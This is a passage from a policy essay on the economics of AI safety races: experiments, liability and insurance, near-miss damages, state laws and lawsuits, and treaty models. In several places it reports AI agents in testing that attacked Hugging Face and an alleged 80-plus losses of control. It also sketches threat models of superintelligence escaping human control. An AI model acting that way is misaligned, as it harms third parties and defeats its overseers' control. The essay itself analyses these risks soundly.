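In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people act as rival technology companies in an online game. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more straight away. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100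 points, worth £2.

Unsafe choices put the winner at risk of losing everything. A player who always chose unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and a player who chose unsafe half the time faced half that risk. When the maximum was 90%, two players who always chose safe would average about 59 points each, compared with about 7 each for two who always chose unsafe.

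The players nevertheless chose the unsafe option 56% of the time in the 90% group, the same as in the 60% group, and 64% of the time in the 10% group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. The players' taste for risk, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group later, and the difference between it and the others is fairly small (about a third of a standard deviation).

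Exploratory analysis, done after the planned tests and more likely to pick up chance results, showed two patterns. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later, though this was less certain.

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafe more often than players who were ahead only when both had just chosen safe, and this difference was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafe themselves, those who were ahead tended to choose it more often than those who were behind. All the factors together explained only a small part of players' choices.

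Only the winner bore the loss in the experiment, so it doesn't test Tan's cancellation. A private loss should deter people more than a shared one, so it is rather discouraging that raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no difference. But players did respond to each other, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do. If people tend to copy their rivals, restraint might spread as well as recklessness. However, the analysis doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the next, and strangers playing for £2 are an imperfect guide to companies with boards, investors and billions of dollars at stake.

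### What the companies have agreed to

AI companies' conduct in 2026 fits the idea that they want to slow down together but not alone. In July, more than 1,100 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call.

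On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined President Trump in signing a more modest agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed.

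The audits could still make AI safer. If they led every company in Gan's model to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the companies would respond to the lower danger by racing harder, raising the share used for capability research from 50% to 75% and leaving no computing power to serve customers. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. The model can't be used to predict whether the audits will work, but it does show that good audits alone wouldn't remove the reason to rush.

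A voluntary promise to go slower probably wouldn't last either, because each company would gain by breaking it. This may be why people calling for restraint have turned to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

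The waiting period is the part that most resembles Gan's common rule. If it delayed every company equally, none would fall behind the others, and at Gan's discount rate a three-month wait would reduce each company's expected value by less than 1%. A company that waited alone for three months would lose more than 8%. But a national law can't bind competitors abroad.

### Do common rules protect the companies that ask for them?

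Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Large companies can afford auditors and lawyers that a new competitor can't, so they may gain more from a strict rule that keeps others out than they spend complying with it. A waiting period that delays everyone equally also leaves the current leader in front.

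This charge is harder to dismiss because, in the race models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, fewer competitors usually means less danger. A safety campaigner and a would-be monopolist could therefore ask for the same law. Joint limits on research also resemble a cartel, in which companies agree to compete less. Gan thinks the law could distinguish agreements about safety and the pace of research from agreements about prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

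Still, a rule isn't necessarily bad because a company stands to gain from it. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players gain from a fine that makes them careful, and many steamboat owners wanted the government to license engineers. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support common rules not only out of public spirit but also because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. That also explains how a chief executive can sincerely ask for limits while spending billions to develop AI faster.

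The details of a rule are better evidence than the motives of the people proposing it. A required wait before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one falls mainly on the few leading companies. An expensive licence for every AI model would fall hardest on small firms and do little to slow the leaders. Amodei's proposals include some of both burdens, since large companies can more easily afford the fixed cost of testing and assessment. A law could reduce the burden on small firms by applying only to the most capable models and by funding some of the testing with public money or a levy on the largest developers.

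## Whether AI developers can be made to bear the cost of a catastrophe

A waiting period directly controls what AI companies do. The more traditional remedy leaves the decision to them but makes them pay for the harm they cause. Narayanan and Kapoor think this remedy ended earlier races to the bottom. It works only if the companies can pay.

The firm in the earlier example, whose accident would cost its neighbours 1,000, spent 20 on safety under strict liability. If it owns only 200, a court can't collect more than that.

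| Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Firm's expected cost if it can pay 1,000 | Firm's expected cost if it can pay only 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 20 |
| 20 | 4% | 60 | 28 |
| 60 | 2% | 80 | 64 |

The firm again spends nothing on safety, as it did when the law ignored the harm. This is the *judgment-proof problem*. A worse accident doesn't change the last column, because a firm with 200 loses 200 whether the damage is 1,000 or a billion.

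Large companies can have this problem too, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, citing strong evidence from environmental damage. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, a company worth $1 trillion could pay for 100,000 deaths, while a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. In practice the company would have much less than $1 trillion to pay with, because most of an AI company's value comes from expected future profits, which would probably vanish after the disaster.

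If a disaster killed everyone, there would be no court to award damages and nobody to receive them. The AI developer's employees would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful. But 8,000 employees are only about a millionth of the world's population, so the staff of a company that size would bear about a millionth of the loss of life.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes ways to make liability work for very large harms. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, he distinguishes insurable risks, for which ordinary damages can make a company pay, from uninsurable ones, where the harm would be so large that no court could enforce the award. Most of the proposed changes to liability work better for insurable risks.

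### How much safety the market buys by itself

Companies have commercial reasons to spend more on safety than the law requires. A travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice may lose those customers, so it will pay for a safer chatbot. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it. The firms bear the cost of accidents, but the provider and the firms can all reduce accidents by collecting more safety training data.

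Competition generally makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer model lowers a firm's costs and lets it take business from its rivals, so each firm spends partly to get ahead. This race improves safety, which supports the continuity view's claim that markets reduce some of the risk.

However, the provider may spend too little on safety. Its safety work benefits every firm that uses the model, but it has to bargain with each of them over fees and gets back only part of that benefit. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they don't reach such a deal when each negotiates separately.

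Tsoy also finds that when a firm relies on its own safety data, the amount it collects rises with the square root of what accidents cost it, assuming that doubling the data halves the number of accidents. Accidents would have to become four times as expensive for the firm to halve their number. A minimum safety standard also raises spending in the model, although a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market.

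Tsoy considers only errors smaller than catastrophes, such as toxic language and unqualified advice. Even for these errors, the model's main measure of welfare doesn't directly count the harm to consumers. The result is therefore encouraging about chatbot errors that embarrass a business such as a travel agency, but it doesn't show whether a company would protect strangers from a disaster that does more damage than the company is worth.

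### Compulsory insurance

An insurer can have much more money than the firm it covers, so it can pay for damage that the firm could not. Suppose the law makes the firm with 200 buy insurance for the full 1,000. An insurer that can see how careful the firm is, and sets the premium equal to the expected damage, will charge 100 if the firm spends nothing on safety, 40 if it spends 20, and 20 if it spends 60. The firm can afford any of these premiums. Its total costs, including safety spending, are then 100, 60 and 80, so it spends 20 on safety.

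The firm wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily. Without it, careless work costs the firm 20 on average. With it, the firm's lowest possible cost is 60. The extra 40 pays mostly for damage that would otherwise fall on other people. Weil therefore wants the law to require insurance for training and deploying advanced AI. In a talk advertised by Harvard College (2026), he proposed that the required coverage increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

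Insurance makes firms careful only if insurers can tell how careful they are. If an insurer charges careful and careless firms the same, the premium gives firms no reason to spend on safety. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums. They could still inspect a developer's security and testing, as marine insurers inspect ships, but they would be guessing how much each precaution lowers the risk.

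The insurer can also run out of money. Insurers can cover house fires because few customers have one on the same day. If an AI system damaged thousands of businesses at once, the claims would arrive together, and the insurer would itself be unable to pay them in full.

### A pool like the nuclear industry's

The American nuclear industry faced this problem in the 1950s. Insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, far less than a bad accident might cost, and companies didn't want to build reactors on those terms. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised another $500 million in government money and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million.

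Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool funded by reactor owners. Today the operator's own insurance pays the first $500 million or so. If that isn't enough, the owner of every large American reactor has to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the total is around $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond that.

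American nuclear operators pool their liability for accidents, which gives each a financial interest in the safety of the others. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects their plants, though they also feared that another accident might close the whole industry. AI companies in a similar pool would have a reason to monitor their rivals' safety, and they understand the technology better than most regulators do.

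A pool also weakens each firm's incentive to be careful. If five firms split the 1,000 of damage equally, the one that caused it pays only 200, and its expected costs are again 20, 28 and 64. The pool would have to inspect its members or charge careless ones more. This matters more for AI than for nuclear power because AI has so few leading developers. Five companies could perhaps raise $16 billion between them, but a $10 trillion disaster would cost them $2 trillion each.

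When the Fukushima nuclear disaster happened in 2011, Japanese law made the operator, Tokyo Electric, liable for all the damage, with no cap, but required only 120 billion yen of financial cover. By 2016 the government put the cost of the disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, about 180 times the required cover and, in dollars, more than ten times the American pool. Tokyo Electric couldn't pay, and the government took control of it in 2012. Removing a legal cap on liability achieves little when a company's assets are worth less than the cap.

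*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses the precedent of nuclear power to discuss AI losses that are catastrophic but still insurable. It supports strict liability for developers partly because, according to earlier research, they can usually prevent harm most cheaply. The nuclear precedent is encouraging for insurable losses. For larger losses, a government that pays what insurance doesn't cover is subsidising the risk unless it charges for that guarantee in advance.

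### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens, when they cause a smaller harm. They would pay through *punitive damages*, which are payments beyond the victim's loss that courts normally use to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would also allow them when a company causes a modest harm that could easily have been much larger.

Suppose a company's work carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million. If the same work has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss, a court could charge $10 billion for each near miss. The company would then expect to pay $100 million, the same as the expected harm, and a large company could afford the $10 billion award.

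But this only works if near misses are fairly common. If the chance of one were 1 in 5,000, the award would have to be $500 billion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. If the disaster came without warning, there would be nothing to sue over beforehand. Weil acknowledges this limit in another piece for LawAI, where he also points out that liability can't make a leading company pay for the harm it does by making its rivals race harder.

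Companies might also prevent near misses without preventing disasters, for example by training a model to avoid small, visible misbehaviour while the danger of a large failure stays the same. Weil concedes this in a discussion of his post *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He wants damages to depend heavily on how strongly the risk of a near miss is correlated with the risk of a disaster, so that companies save the most by reducing the near misses that do signal a disaster. That is sensible, but courts would have to estimate a correlation that AI researchers themselves don't know.

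American courts may not be able to award punitive damages this large. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss did $100 million of damage, a $10 billion punitive award would be a hundred times the compensation. Legislation might help, and Weil suggests that lawmakers announce strict liability and punitive damages before the first case, since companies won't take more care today because of a penalty they don't expect.

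Heavier liability can also discourage useful work. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it appeared that product liability might be extended. Some of the implants that were never developed may have been unsafe, but others would presumably have helped patients.

### Charging before any harm

All these remedies make the company pay before a disaster happens. A tax on risk or a safety standard goes further, because neither depends on the company being able to pay for one.

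But the government then has to estimate the danger in advance, and estimates for AI catastrophes vary widely. A tax based on a 1 in 1,000 risk would be ten times as high as one based on 1 in 10,000, and each might have respectable supporters.

In some cases the expected harm may be infinite, which leaves no sensible average to put into the calculation. Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) examines this problem. Suppose people's welfare is −1/c, where c is the share of today's consumption they have left. Halving their consumption takes welfare from −1 to −2, and halving it again takes it to −4. The expected harm is finite if each further halving is only a quarter as likely as the one before. But if each is half as likely, every halving adds about as much to the expected harm as the one before, and the total is infinite because consumption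 can be halved without limit.

Probabilities that shrink this slowly have *fat tails*. Weitzman argued that we should expect them when we have little data on extreme events, because such events may be more likely than we think. Combined with a welfare formula like this one, fat tails seem to imply that society should give up almost anything today for a little more safety, a result he called the *dismal theorem*. He didn't conclude that people should spend everything on preventing climate change. If we assume a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be, the amount society should give up is finite, but it depends mostly on the limit we choose.

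William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. People would have to be willing to pay without limit to avoid a tiny chance of losing all consumption, and they aren't, since they cross busy roads to buy a newspaper. Society would also have to be unable to learn about the danger and act in time. Robert Pindyck added in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that once the harm has an upper limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

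The critics are right that the infinity in Weitzman's argument comes from its assumptions. But for AI, the two sides disagree about whether society can learn and act in time. The useful part of Weitzman's argument is that we may learn very little about the expected cost of extreme AI accidents from more data on ordinary ones.

### How much to spend on preventing extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) avoids infinite values by using the ordinary value of a life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

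The value of removing a risk isn't the amount to spend, since the money may not remove it. Jones gives a rule of thumb for the best ratio of safety spending to consumption:

effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life

He suggests 0.01 for effectiveness, which means that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The risk is 1%, and the value of a life is 180 times a person's yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%, so even this cautious calculation supports spending almost 2% of GDP.

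Jones's full model gives a much larger figure. The main case assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone about ten years from now. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This leaves out future generations, and counting one more generation the size of today's raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP a year.

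Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. With the main case's other assumptions, spending nothing would be best if the risk were 0.1%, or if it were 1% and spending were one-fifth as effective.

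Whether to develop AI is a separate question. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner assume that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year and still conclude that society should develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. Jones had earlier found that much larger risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer.

The weakest number in Jones's calculation is the effectiveness of spending, because there is no record of how much extinction risk a billion dollars removes. His result is still useful because it doesn't require extreme views about AI or the distant future. A 1% risk, valued as governments value road safety, is enough to justify spending large sums if the money reduces the risk somewhat. But the calculation finds the best level of spending for society as a whole, and a company that bears a tiny part of the loss has no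 comparable reason to spend that much. Jones sees "huge externalities" in what AI companies do, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

### Adopting slowly while learning

If nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, waiting may help people find out. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might prove very harmful.

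In their example, a disaster initially has a 20% chance of ever happening. If it does happen, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology by then can't go back to the old one, and they suffer damage worth one to five times their output. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a disaster is still coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and to about 3% after 40.

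An industry should switch to the new technology when the extra output is worth more than the risk of being trapped with it in a disaster. At the start, the chance of a disaster arriving this year and trapping a given industry is 20% × 5% × 50%, or 0.5%. Industries where the damage would be small should switch first, and the most dangerous ones should wait. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises annual output growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

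Surprisingly, a better technology spreads more slowly in the model. This is partly because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and that damage keeps growing. The 3.8% growth rate is also very close to the 4% interest rate, so the distant future counts for a lot and a few decades of delay matter little. The result is sensitive to these assumptions, and when the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

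Without a tax, firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. To correct this, the tax should equal the yearly chance of getting trapped multiplied by the present value of the damage to others. For an industry where that damage is twice its output, I calculate that the tax would initially be 71% of output (0.5% × 2 × 71, where 0.5% is the yearly chance of getting trapped and 71 converts yearly damage to present value).

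The factor of 71 converts a yearly loss that grows with the technology into its value today. With the faster-growing technology, the factor is 500 and the tax is five times the industry's output, which amounts to a ban.

A single tax rate for every industry can't ensure that the most dangerous ones adopt AI last. A social network, for example, may profit so much from spreading disinformation that it would pay the tax and adopt early, despite the great harm to everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk industries choose freely while the most dangerous ones wait until the technology has proved fairly safe. They see a similar idea in the EU's AI Act, which has stricter rules for high-risk uses.

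Their model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how much they use the technology. Gans disagrees, according to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*. He thinks some harms, such as AI replacing workers, are hard to assess without real use, so slowing down makes little sense if people can reverse adoption later. Both arguments depend on whether people can undo a mistake. Neither deals well with danger during development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing, and no industry had adopted them.

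### What the law requires now

Most new AI laws rely on disclosure, with fairly small fines for companies that don't comply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

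| Law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act, for developers of general models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, an incident is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is a thousandth of that damage threshold and a ten-millionth of the damage from a $10 trillion disaster. The European fine could reach $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. That is large enough for a board to take seriously, but still far less than the damage from a $10 trillion disaster.

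The comparison is a little unfair, because these fines are for a missing report or a broken promise, and victims can still sue for their losses. From December 9, 2026, new European product liability rules will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective software. But those lawsuits can't recover more than a developer is able to pay (the judgment-proof problem), and the fines are too small to make up for the shortfall. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to carry insurance.

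Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. An audit can find a problem before anyone is harmed, which is useful even if the company could not pay for the damage. How well the audits work will depend heavily on who chooses the auditors. If developers do, auditors may have the same reason to be lenient as the steamboat inspectors who competed for owners' fees after 1838.

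States are also using older laws. Aguirre expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines "inconsequential to these companies", so he wants executives to be personally liable. The Florida Attorney General's Office is trying to hold one liable in its case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm from ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's claims include negligence and strict liability, and that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. An executive can pay far less than a company, but the risk of personal ruin may be a stronger deterrent than a fine that falls on shareholders.

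California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, is a better test of whether the law can respond to a near miss. The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office argues, much as Pigou did about factory smoke, that the public shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments.

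California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its unfair-competition law, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted every customer whom OpenAI allegedly misled.

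Weil's method would base the penalty on the danger instead. If each incident had even a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a $10 trillion disaster, the expected harm would be $10 million per incident, compared with a penalty of $5,000. Nobody knows the real chance, and it may be much lower for most of these incidents. But the 80 incidents in testing suggest that near misses happen often enough for his method to be applied.

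The court order that California wants may matter more than the money. The state is asking a judge to make OpenAI change how it develops and tests its models, which would work like a safety standard for one company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who objected that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company has found. That doesn't excuse OpenAI if the allegations are true, but an order against OpenAI alone could leave its competitors free to keep testing in the same way.

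## Whether countries can restrain AI while they compete

A California judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, but can't do the same to a company in Beijing. Taxes, liability and safety standards depend on a government that can enforce them on firms, and no authority can enforce rules on the most powerful governments. So when harm crosses a border, countries have to agree on limits, and each has to keep finding the agreement worthwhile.

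### Treaties that enforce themselves

The economist Scott Barrett asked in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) which treaties countries would both join and keep. Suppose ten countries share a pollution problem. Each can cut its pollution at a cost of 5, and each cut is worth 2 to every country, including the one that makes it. If all ten cut, each pays 5 and gains 20. But a country gains only 2 from its own cut, so it would rather benefit from the others' cuts without making its own, which economists call *free riding*.

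Suppose the members of a treaty do whatever is best for them as a group. Two members wouldn't cut, because each would give up 5 and get back only 4. Three members would, because each would give up 5 and get back 6. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then stop cutting and the country that left would lose its net gain of 1. In a treaty of four, each member has a net gain of 3, but a member that left would get 6 from the others' cuts without making its own. So only three countries stay in, and the world gains 45 out of a possible 150.

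A more serious problem doesn't produce a bigger treaty. If each cut is worth 4 to every country, two members are enough to make cutting worthwhile, so only two stay in, and the world gains 70 out of a possible 350. If each cut is worth only 0.6, nine of the ten countries join, but even full cooperation would gain only 10. Barrett concluded that this kind of treaty attracts many members mainly when it achieves little.

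The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did much better. It limited and later phased out CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and every member of the United Nations has joined. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett gives much of the credit to a rule that barred members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty.

Suppose that in the first example, trade with each other country is worth 1, and members refuse to trade with outsiders. When seven countries have joined, an outsider loses 7 in trade. If it joins, it loses 3 from making its own cut (5 minus the benefit of 2) and 2 in trade with the remaining outsiders, so it joins, and the other two follow. When only five have joined, an outsider loses 5 by staying out and 7 by joining, so the treaty doesn't grow. The Montreal Protocol avoided starting with too little participation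 by taking effect only after countries with two thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it.

The Montreal Protocol had other advantages besides its trade rule. The United States expected to gain even from acting alone, industry soon had substitutes, and rich members helped poor ones with the cost. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, had no similar trade rule. Almost everything countries trade takes fossil fuels to make, so a trade ban would have been very expensive for members. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada withdrew when it was going to miss its target.

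AI looks more like CFCs in one respect, because only a few countries can make the most advanced chips, and members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell them to outsiders. But the United States already keeps its best chips from China, so it can't threaten to cut them off, although it could offer to resume sales. Barrett also assumes that countries don't mind if others gain more than they do, while the United States and China each worry about falling behind.

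Some shared dangers are easier to handle than pollution. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett points out that eradicating smallpox required every country to stop the disease, so once all the others had stopped it, the last one had a strong reason to do the same. Losing control of AI might be similar if one careless country could endanger everyone. But countries also need to know how much restraint is enough. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which groups playing for money usually avoided a disaster when they knew the exact threshold for it, and nearly always failed when they didn't. Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to become uncontrollable.

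### Do AI accidents stay at home?

Narayanan and Kapoor think most AI accidents don't need a treaty. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a country with lax rules on the use of AI mainly harms its own people. If it lets hospitals use an unreliable diagnostic tool, its own patients suffer, so it has good reason to regulate even if other countries don't. They conclude that there is "no straightforward reason to expect arms races between countries" over this kind of safety.

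Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. States raced to build bombs, but they didn't race to build power stations in the same way. People living near the reactors bore the risk, and in many countries they opposed nuclear power so strongly that it never fulfilled its promise. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a government might accept accidents at home so that its AI industry could win abroad, but in 2025 they saw no sign of this. When American politicians talked about a race, they meant building models rather than deploying them carelessly.

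The comparison works for hospitals, banks and cars, so Europe and the United States can regulate these differently without endangering each other much. But nuclear accidents can affect other countries. After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout before the Soviet government admitted the accident, and some British sheep farmers faced restrictions until 2012.

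Narayanan and Kapoor's claim also leaves out the risks most likely to cross borders. They set aside military AI and discuss cyberattacks on other countries separately, as misuse. An engineered disease would spread wherever people travel. Their argument covers accidents that happen when people use AI, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. Those agents could as easily have attacked a company in another country, and a system that escaped human control entirely would be more dangerous. So national rules may be enough for most uses of AI, but a few of the worst risks still require an agreement between rival countries.

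### The case for racing, and the trust problem

Some people think the United States should try to build superintelligence first. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out the argument for racing, then argues against it. According to that argument, superintelligence might give its first owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps by letting it disable an enemy's nuclear weapons, so a state that cares most about survival can't let a rival build it first.

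Racing can be rational even for a government that knows the danger. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so building it halves the risk.

But the 20% could change. China may be racing partly because the United States is, and if an agreement could bring the chance below 10%, holding back would be safer. Katzke and Futerman also think the race is more dangerous than its supporters admit, for reasons that follow from the supporters' own assumptions.

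- If superintelligence would leave a rival defenceless, that rival has a reason to attack the data centres before anyone finishes building it. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the war stays limited.
- A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it if its makers lost control. A race leaves them less time to prevent this.
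- If its makers did keep control, a small group of people would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Americans could win the race and lose their democracy.

The record on the danger of attack is mixed. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964 but decided not to. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Supporters of a race will find the argument about democracy harder to answer, because many of them want the United States to win to protect democracy.

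Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman model the race as a *trust dilemma* (also called an assurance game) instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance (about 11%) that its rival will too. Inspections wouldn't have to be perfect to provide that much confidence.

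The result depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. Someone who thinks the United States could win safely might value it at 12, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again, with racing the better choice whatever China does. Katzke and Futerman have a good reply to people who expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly and overwhelm every army, because such a system would also be the hardest to control. Their reply is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring steady economic and military gains. They accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, but companies may not be able to tell in advance when one will turn into the other.

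### When a pause serves a government's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a disaster would have to be for a selfish state to prefer pausing. Two states each choose to pause or race. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, while one that wins after pausing causes none. Winning safely is worth 1, and both states lose *C* if there is a disaster. If the winner takes everything, the loser gets 0.

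For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds for *C*:

| Conditions | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but a head start matters less | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the thresholds, the states face a trust dilemma. Sharing the benefits of AI with the loser makes restraint easier, and so does uncertainty about who would win.

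An unequal race brings a different problem. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, the winner takes everything, and a disaster would mean a loss of 2. The leader then prefers to pause even if the other state races. The state that is behind still prefers to race, because the leader's pause raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Supporters of racing fear this outcome. Roussel and colleagues quote a critic at the American Enterprise Institute who warned that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and noted that the head of Alibaba had announced plans to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

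In Tan's model of a race, a worse disaster gives nobody a reason to stop, because the rival would go ahead anyway. In this model, a worse disaster can make a state pause even while its rival races. The difference comes from the generous assumption that a state that pauses can still win, which it does 18% of the time against an equal rival that races. Its pause is therefore more like careful development than a ban. If pausing meant giving up any chance of winning, it would not reduce the danger from a rival that was certain to continue, and the size of the disaster would not affect the state's choice, as in Tan's model. A mutual pause could still be stable, because then neither state would be creating the danger.

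Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make such a pause more likely. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the Biden administration's executive order of the same year. Public concern does seem widespread, but the order is weak evidence of a lasting trend because the next administration rescinded it. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that a government facing an election may care more about the next two years than about the country's long-term interest.

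### Keeping a rival behind

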